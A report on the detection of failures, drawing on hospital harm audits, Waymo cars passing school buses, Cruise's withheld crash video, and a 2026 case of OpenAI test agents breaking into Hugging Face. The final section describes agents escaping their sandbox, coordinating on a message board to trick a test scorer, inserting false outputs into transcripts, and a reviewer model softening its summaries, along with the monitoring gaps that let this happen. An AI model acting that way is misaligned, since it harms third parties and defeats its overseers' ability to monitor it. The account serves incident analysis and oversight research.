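Investigators then wrote to the 195 hospitals concerned, naming each patient and describing the event, and asked whether any incident reporting system had captured it. The 189 hospitals that replied accounted for 293 events, of which staff had reported 40, or 14%. All 189 had a general system for reporting harm, and 132 also had specialised systems, such as those for infections.

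Staff were no better at reporting the worst cases, and had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported cases included a death from septic shock and four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners. Yet staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. A fall happens at a definite moment, while an infection develops over days and can look like part of the illness.

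Classen and colleagues (2011) had earlier compared three detection methods on the same records in three hospitals, so differences between patients could not explain the different results. Record review found most of the harm, and voluntary staff reports found very little.

### Unrecognised harm and unreported harm

HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported the other 253 events. The percentages below are shares of all 293 events and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

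| Outcome or administrators' explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff probably did not see it as reportable | 62% |
| – No perceptible error caused it | 12% |
| – It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| – It did little harm, or staff had relieved the harm | 11% |
| – It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| – Such events are frequent | 8% |
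| – Symptoms appeared after discharge | 5% |
| – The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| – No reason given | 2% |
| Staff commonly report such events but did not report this one | 25% |

In most of the 62%, staff may well have noticed and treated the patient's condition without thinking of it as an incident. A promise of confidentiality, like the one NASA gives pilots, would therefore probably bring in few of these cases. A clear list of reportable events might help more. Administrators at the 34 hospitals with at least one reported event said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of what staff had to report.

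The other 25% are closer to harm that staff knew about but did not report. Administrators suspected that staff lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. However, the administrators were explaining other people's omissions about two years later, and the study did not ask the nurses and doctors themselves. The table does not list fear of punishment, but staff who were afraid would have had little reason to tell an administrator. The 25% therefore does not show how often staff deliberately withheld reports.

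Even by the administrators' own standard, the systems performed poorly. Of the events that staff reported or that administrators would have expected them to report, the systems captured 14 out of 39, or a little over a third.

### The 2025 audit and the question of improvement

In July 2025 the inspector general published a second study. It traced harm identified in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, a new review of records from October 2018. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) gives the sample and the number of captured events, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports further results.

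| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Month of discharge | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Medicare patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
| Events on which hospitals replied | 293 (97%) | 266 (89%) |
| Delay before hospitals replied | About 2 years | 4 to 5 years |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting or other surveillance |
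| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 253 (86%) | About 130 (49%) |
| Unclear | – | About 42 (16%) |

Maxwell writes that the fall in missed events from 86% to 49% "suggests improvement". Part of that fall comes from the new category of unclear cases. If hospitals missed all of those too, they missed 65% of events. The captured share still rose from 14% to 35%, a difference too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size.

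But the wider definition of capture could explain much of the rise. According to Fierce Healthcare, a review of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events in the 2025 study, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. At the time of the first study, administrators at 18 of the 34 hospitals interviewed said they already combined staff reports with record reviews, but the 14% covers only events that reached an incident reporting system. If half of the 94 events captured in the later study were known only through other forms of surveillance, incident reporting alone would have captured 47 of 266, or 18%, and the difference from 14% could easily be chance.

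Other differences between the studies could have hidden an improvement. In the second study, hospitals had to look up events from four or five years earlier, so they may have lost more of the evidence that they had captured those events. The samples were similar in size and came from the same month of the year, but may have contained different kinds of harm. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of the office's work, warns that changes in method and in the Medicare population prevent a direct comparison of the overall harm rates (27% of patients in 2008 and 25% in 2018). It concludes only that hospitals "may have improved" at capturing harm. That is fair, since a hospital that finds an infection through an automated alert does know about it. But the studies do not show that staff report more than they used to.

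The explanations for missed events had changed little. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and found another 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. For 16%, recording the event was not standard practice (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). Several hospitals required staff to report harm only if it led to serious injury or death. Another 4% became apparent after discharge, and staff acknowledged that their systems should have captured 8%.

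Eight percent of the missed events is only about 10. A hospital group that counted only those as failures, and left aside the unclear ones, could claim to have captured 94 of 104 events, or 90%. Under the physician reviewers' definition, the capture rate for the same patients is 35%. An operator's own capture rate therefore means little unless someone else can check which events it counted.

### Disagreements about what counts as harm

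The trade commentary *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?*, published by RACmonitor, argues that the inspector general's reviewers used the word "harm" far too broadly. In one case it describes, staff correctly fitted a feeding tube to a stroke patient who could not swallow. The patient breathed in some of the feed and developed pneumonia, which the reviewers called harm. The commentary says most of the events were known side effects of this kind, and that the label unfairly implies that someone was at fault.

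The objection is reasonable if readers take the harm rate as a measure of bad care. The reviewers judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the events in the 2018 sample. The objection has less force against the capture rate, which concerns what hospitals know. Pneumonia may be unavoidable in one patient with a feeding tube, but a hospital would still want to know if one ward had twice as many cases as another. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events Toolkit*, a guide to record review, recommends counting harm from every cause because this makes comparisons over time easier. It also notes that staff often fail to acknowledge harm because it is so routine.

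A hospital can count a broad range of harms without asking nurses to report every side effect. It could count infections from laboratory results, for example, and staff could then write reports on the events that need an explanation. It is therefore less worrying that incident reports miss many harms if the hospital has other ways of counting the common ones.

Physicians can also disagree about individual cases. One hospital in the 2025 study did not report a bowel infection to the federal infection register because it believed the patient already had it when admitted. The inspector general's physicians concluded that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. Another panel might decide such a case differently, but the overall rate is somewhat reassuring because other reviewers have found a similar one. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a Massachusetts patient safety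 agency, cites a study in which Harvard researchers read thousands of randomly chosen charts from 11 hospitals and found at least one adverse event in 24% of stays.

### What the charts leave out

Reviewers can find only harm that left a trace in the records. If a nurse gives the wrong drug and nobody connects it with the patient's later dizziness, the chart may not show the error. The first screening in the 2012 study could also have missed harm that produced none of its three signs. Staff are unlikely to have reported events they did not notice, so the events that reviewers missed make the true capture rate lower than 14%.

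The 14% figure may also be too low. HHS OIG acknowledged that hospitals might have failed to find old reports or withheld them for fear of liability. Staff may also have filed reports on harm that they left out of the chart. The investigators looked for reports that matched the events reviewers had found, but did not start from the hospitals' reports and look for matching chart entries. Comparing in both directions, as in the two-list estimate, would have given some idea of how much harm the reviewers missed.

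The audits also leave out near misses, such as when a nurse notices a wrong label before giving a drug, because reviewers look for harm. Hospitals ask staff to report near misses, but the 14% doesn't measure how often they do.

### Events that hospitals knew about but did not pass on

Some states require hospitals to report certain serious events, and the Medicare agency requires reports of certain infections. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* examined adverse events from 2008 and found that state rules required hospitals to report an estimated 12% of them, but hospitals had reported 1%. In most of the unreported cases, the hospital's own incident system had not identified the event, so a stricter duty to report to the state would have had little effect on those cases.

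Maxwell examined only the 94 events in the later sample that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, and hospitals reported 5. The states should have received eight reports and got one. Two of the missing reports concerned harm that contributed to a patient's death. In one of those cases, the patient had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital could not confirm whether it had told the state. Confusion about the rules probably contributed to the low numbers, although hospitals also have an interest in interpreting unclear rules in their own favour. Fifteen events are too few for a reliable national rate, but they show that better detection inside a hospital does not guarantee that a regulator will hear about the harm.

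### Why a rise in reports can be good news

Report counts can mislead when used to track one hospital over time, just as they can when used to compare two airports. Suppose a hospital has 200 harm events a year and staff report 14% of them, or 28. After a training campaign, the hospital has 160 events a year and staff report 35%, or 56. Reports have doubled although harm events have fallen by a fifth. A regulator that ranked hospitals by number of reports would mark this one down, and the hospital's managers would learn to discourage reporting.

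Administrators at 10 of the 34 hospitals in the 2012 study described this difficulty, and those at 22 said that underreporting made their measurements of harm inaccurate. They also worried that underreporting shifted money towards easily noticed events such as falls and away from blood clots. They relied on the reports anyway, mainly because the people involved could explain what had happened in more detail than other sources. Only 5 of the 40 reported events led to a change in policy or practice, because hospitals judged that most of the others did not reflect a wider problem.

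Regular record reviews could provide the missing denominator, but they take a lot of skilled labour. The bodies that inspect hospitals seldom check how well a reporting system works. Most hospitals meet Medicare's requirement to track harm by passing an inspection by an approved accreditation organisation. In the 2012 study, officials from the three organisations told the inspector general that their inspectors would not examine how a hospital detected harm unless evidence of a problem emerged. In 2025 the inspector general recommended that the Medicare agency make inspectors prioritise this requirement. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* lists the recommendation as closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

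## Driverless cars: failures counted by a school district's cameras

The public school district in Austin, Texas, has had cameras on all its buses since 2016. They record vehicles that break Texas law by passing a bus while its stop arm is out, and the district mails the owner a fine. During the 2025–26 school year the cameras recorded about two dozen violations by driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. None caused a crash, but several happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them, and the district could show this without seeing any of the company's data.

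### From one video to nineteen violations

The case that drew attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report as evidence and no reports from the manufacturer. The agency still thought similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week.

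The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school police to review their own recordings. Bus drivers had not told them about any Waymo cars, an assistant chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had been recording the cars' violations since August, and the district had been sending tickets to the company, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. But these were a few among thousands of tickets, and the police did not understand the nature of the violations until they watched the videos. The district first contacted Waymo in late October, after a dozen violations, according to Hoodline's *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025), which relays a local newspaper's report.

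On 5 November, Waymo told the district in a letter that it had updated its software to resolve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that they had now counted 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

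### What Waymo knew

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

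Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September and says its own field monitoring identified it. This may or may not be the Atlanta incident, since Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA describes one that stopped. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses and found the cause. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November.

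The filing therefore shows that Waymo had found a cause within about six weeks of the first event. It does not show who noticed the pattern first, because Waymo does not say when its monitoring picked up that event or why its engineers began their analysis. They may have started from the company's own data, the Atlanta video or the tickets. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident.

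On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025), cited the 19 violations the district had counted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* and asked whether Waymo had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to file one. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software.

Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district had recorded 19 violations by then, the first on or soon after 19 August, when school started. Most cars received the faulty release about a month after that date. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, the recall left at least seven of the district's violations unexplained.

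### Violations after the repair

| Date | Event | Austin violations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | District contacts Waymo | 12 |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix | – |
| 20 November | District demands a halt during bus hours | 19 |
| 1 December | First recorded violation after the fix | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 20 |
| Late January 2026 | NTSB opens an investigation | 23 or 24 |
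| 25 March | A further violation, which the NTSB adds to its investigation | – |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked | – |

The five violations in the district's November letter are weak evidence against the fix. The last was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the software, so the cars may still have been running the old version. The violations do show that Waymo's assurance of 5 November was premature.

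The district cited a violation on 1 December as proof that the changes had not solved the problem, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Cameras recorded more violations on 11, 12 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total to 24, according to Particle News' *Austin schools report new Waymo bus violations despite recall*. Education Week (2026) gives 23. Another violation followed on 14 January.

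Waymo told CBS News that its performance had improved materially since the update, but there were too few violations that winter to confirm this. Its cars committed about 1.5 violations a week before the update. They committed six in the eight weeks from 17 November to 14 January, but holidays closed the schools for about three of those weeks. At the old rate, they would have committed about eight in the other five weeks, and a drop from eight to six could easily be chance.

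The violation on 12 January also had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The recall had changed the rule that made cars move out of a bus's way, so it could not prevent a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

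In November 2026, NHTSA opened its inquiry into the recall because most of the incidents in its investigation had happened after 17 November 2025. If those incidents include the district's first 19 violations, they must also include at least 20 later ones, several times as many as news reports had described in Austin. Some of the later ones may have come from other cities or from Waymo's own records. The fix may still have made a difference, since the period after it was much longer than the period before.

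Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is better evidence of improvement than its earlier statements, because at the old rate Austin's cameras alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the school weeks between late March and early November, assuming the cameras and the taxis operated as before. The November fix did not work, but a later change may have. The NTSB has not yet published its final report.

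### What the cameras added to the logs

Waymo's records are far more detailed than the district's. They can include what the sensors detected, where the software planned to drive and what a remote assistant answered. A bus camera could not have shown that a car moved because of a feature for priority vehicles.

The district's definition of the failure did not depend on its cause. Under Texas law, a driver who passes a school bus with its stop arm out commits a violation, whatever the reason. Waymo's recall, by contrast, concerned one fault in one series of software releases. A company can confirm that its repair fixes the fault it identified and still have cars that illegally pass school buses. Hospitals' capture rates likewise depended on whose definition of harm the auditors used.

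The same cameras then provided a test of the repair, because they recorded under the same rule before and after 17 November and Waymo could not change what they counted. If the regulator had relied on Waymo's own before-and-after figures, it would have had to check which events the company had included. An investigator using the district's videos only needs to see whether the stop arm was out.

The cameras cover only one district's buses and do not show how often Waymo cars stopped correctly. More taxis on the road would produce more violations even if each car drove as well as before. The district also needed time to process its recordings. Its lawyers learned of three of the 19 violations between 18 and 20 November, at least four days after they occurred.

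In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked for much of the missing information, including how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's answers about how it first learned of each incident could also support a two-list estimate, because they would separate the incidents the company found itself from those the district reported to it. Waymo's list would add at least one event, the 22 September incident that Waymo identifies as the first and that did not lead to a citation.

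### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo defends its cars mainly by comparing them with human drivers. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It also claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. If these company figures are right, replacing human drivers with its cars could prevent many injuries, and a city would have reason to keep the service running while Waymo repairs a fault.

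But a crash rate cannot show whether the cars stop for school buses. None of the Austin violations caused a crash, so they did not affect the rate. Taxis also drive only a tiny share of their miles near school buses with their stop arms out, so a failure there can barely change an average over millions of miles. The danger falls mainly on children who expect traffic to have stopped.

Austin's cameras used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now record a little over 7,000. In School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, the district's transport director cites a decrease in repeat offenders. A fine can persuade a driver to stop next time, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so fining one changes nothing in the others until the company repairs the fault.

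Waymo also claimed, more relevantly, that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Testing this would require knowing how often each group encountered stopped buses. Over a 36-week school year, 7,000 violations come to about 195 a week. Waymo's 1.5 a week before the fix was about one in 130 of these. Its cars were therefore doing worse than the average driver then, unless they made up at least one in 130 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. The same calculation for the months after March 2026 would probably favour Waymo.

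### Cruise: the operator held the video

In San Francisco, regulators had to rely on the operator for the most important evidence. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its cameras recorded what happened, including when it then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

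Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told the authorities. In a report published in January 2024, the firm found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but did not point out the dragging. Connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly.

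California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Whichever account is right, the department found out because the other agency had also received information and the two compared what they knew.

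Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a further $500,000. That admission is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Quinn Emanuel, which had found no intent to mislead and had blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

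An outside camera might have helped here, and a rule giving regulators their own copy of the full recording immediately after a serious crash would have. Better monitoring would not have helped, since Cruise knew what had happened within hours.

### What the federal crash-reporting order covers

Cruise had to file those reports with NHTSA under Standing General Order 2021-01, which has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The order applies if the automated system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before the crash. It originally gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update after ten days. NHTSA relaxed these requirements in an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report crashes that, for example, kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They report less serious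 crashes monthly, and only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

Both versions cover the Cruise crash, because the car hit a pedestrian who went to hospital. The original version made Cruise report it promptly, but the reports were incomplete. The amended version would give a company more time to establish the facts, which might prevent honest mistakes, but it would not have given NHTSA an independent way to discover that Cruise had left something out.

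Neither version covers a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA therefore asked for different video depending on whether an incident was reportable under the order, and described the other incidents as potential violations of traffic law. On 28 January 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says a report under the order prompted that investigation, whereas the school bus investigation began with a news story.

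NHTSA could extend the order to violations near school buses. Any reporting rule, including the newer laws for developers of general AI models, has to specify which events trigger it, and a rule limited to actual harm will not cover near misses such as those in Austin. If the list of reportable events had been longer, NHTSA would have received Waymo's own count sooner, but it would still have needed the district's recordings to check whether that count was complete.

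## The Hugging Face intrusion: the victim noticed before the developer

Waymo's cars passed school buses on public roads, where a district's cameras could record them. AI developers test their models on private computers, so outsiders usually don't see a failure unless it reaches their own systems. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own.

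The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Many escaped their test environment and used an improvised message board to look for ways to pass without solving the tasks as set. Several hundred joined an attack on Hugging Face in which agents copied private data.

### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the compromise. The attack ran over a weekend. Hugging Face later improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts had been slower before.

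Hugging Face's staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the events because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff ran an openly available model on their own computers. The reconstruction showed what the attacker had done, but Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed it only to an unnamed "AI agent framework" on 20 July.

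OpenAI gave its account in a technical report published on 26 August. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity on an internal service. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. They did not yet connect it with the Hugging Face intrusion, because the alert concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems.

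During that investigation, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two, and reported that the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account appeared in its records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

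The intrusion was therefore a third-party discovery for OpenAI, but OpenAI did much of the work of finding the source. As at San Pedro Bay, two organisations each held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a clue to the source in the server name, though OpenAI's report does not say whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised it before the call. Without the unrelated alert of 19 July, OpenAI might not have looked through the files.

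### How long the attack lasted

Press accounts give the length of the intrusion as either four and a half days or two and a half days. Both figures come from a technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In the passage that forum user skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the recorded actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, which is 4.5 days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for "roughly two and a half days" of that time.

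OpenAI's table of events is consistent with this. It dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 on 11 July, 2.4 days before the last recorded action, so the 4.5 days include the agents' preparations elsewhere. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) confused the two figures. It reported that an agent was inside Hugging Face for two and a half days before it carried out the 17,600 hacking actions, but those actions span the whole 4.5 days.

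The lags depend on which event counts as the start:

| Start (UTC) | Until the last recorded action, 13 July | Until OpenAI's match, 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | 5.6 days | About 12 days |
| First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, 9 July, 02:28 | 4.5 days | About 11 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July, 04:38 | 2.4 days | About 9 days |

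Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, so its detection lag for the break-in was at most about 2.4 days. OpenAI's was about nine days, and by then the agents had been shut out for a week. The disclosure lags were short. Hugging Face published its announcement three days after cutting off access. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the match and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

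The first row uses the word "regain" because agents had already reached the internet in May. On 26 May, some of them used publicly exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. Hugging Face would have had difficulty noticing the use of these credentials, since an agent with a customer's valid credentials looks much like the customer. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 55 days to connect its agents with a break-in at another company, although some of its staff had noticed the internet access almost at once.

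### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's technical report supports this. The company had a cybersecurity tool watching its research network, alerts for failing services, and on-call staff to investigate them. It also had software that read models' *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working through a task, but this mainly covered AI agents that staff used for coding, not research tests. The test did not include the filters and reviewing models that OpenAI uses in its products, partly because the company wanted to measure the agents' full ability.

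| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Message board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not stated | Knowledge apparently went no further |
| 27 June | Alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | Signal explained away |
| 5 July | Alert after an internal service failed | Incident responders | Shut down and rebuilt the service; hacking tests resumed on 7 July | Leaders did not learn of the message board |
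| 8–13 July | Agents' recorded reasoning and messages | Apparently nobody at the time | None | Data not analysed |

On 27 June, the responders correctly attributed the scanning to a hacking test, whereas Enbridge's analysts had been wrong about column separation. But identifying the test did not make the activity safe. The responders had also found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route through the network, yet they advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI does not explain why. The responders may have been used to odd activity from agents whose task was to hack something.

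The response on 5 July was stronger. Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the same service, took it offline and removed the access that had made this possible. The next day they reported the flaw to the service's manufacturer. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that a message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified one eight days earlier. The repair therefore dealt with the fault staff had found but left the agents able to set up another board. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests restarting.

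OpenAI acknowledges that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Hindsight is a reasonable defence of the decision on 27 June, when responders had a single alert from a test that was supposed to involve hacking. It is a weaker defence of the decision to restart on 7 July, because by then OpenAI had confirmed that agents taking the test had taken control of a system outside their task.

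The report lists no alert between the outage and 19 July, so none of the listed alerts came from the intrusion. It doesn't specify whether any sensor recorded signals too weak to set off an alarm (the detection threshold problem) or whether OpenAI had no suitable sensor in place. Either way, the agents' own text contained plenty of evidence. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Staff who could not read every record might have started with the agents that were stuck.

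### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has restricted the network connections of its research systems and is adding sensors, tripwires and a common monitoring standard. It has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and intends to cover every model with access to tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had decided to stop it.

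OpenAI is also writing rules on which agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, who may stop a test and when to notify outsiders. The rules address a gap from early July, when responders knew something their leaders did not. Some of the work was unfinished in August, including a tool to halt tests across the company. The people who receive the alerts all work for OpenAI, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices.

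OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents' text described what they were doing quite openly. But a monitor built after an incident can be expected to catch that incident, and OpenAI does not give a false alarm rate. If a set of tests involved 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raised a serious alert for one in 1,000, staff would receive 30 false alerts. Checking them at half an hour each would take 15 hours. Too many false alerts could lead staff to dismiss the next one, as pipeline controllers did.

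### The outside review

OpenAI also invited METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood carried out the review. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

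OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the full chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

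They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. The agents' written reasoning showed that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

The review team significantly expanded and revised its report as the data improved. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample would make participation in the attack look more common than it was. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, using a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the main board. The team also corrected some misreadings. For example, it had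 mistaken one agent's name for the name of a phase in a joint project.

Wijk and colleagues also checked how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this sample, they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Hospital auditors calculate similar capture rates, but few incident investigations report one. The estimate applies only to the main board, and agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the internal service had gone through the main board, but the reviewers did not check this carefully.

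The records were less reliable than a pipeline's meter readings because the agents could tamper with them. Agents had inserted false outputs into at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The examples the reviewers saw were small, obvious tests, and the reviewers found no case of an agent erasing earlier entries. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI meant only later changes to stored records.

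The team had so much text to review that it had to rely on AI for most of the reading. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself carried out about 5% of the agents' activity in the attack. The reviewers found that it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's misleading description of a code change was deceptive. The reviewers did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

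### How the press described the evidence

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The full review gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The mistake is understandable because Greenblatt (2026), one of the reviewers, also gave the shorter period in a summary. The longer period includes the alert of 27 June and the outage of early July, but the questions the reviewers had agreed to answer did not cover OpenAI's response to either event.

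The explanation of the motive also changed as more evidence came out. A passage from Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. The reviewers, who had read the agents' messages and reasoning in more detail, concluded that tricking the scorer was a more important motive. Many agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible, which would have left no solutions to steal.

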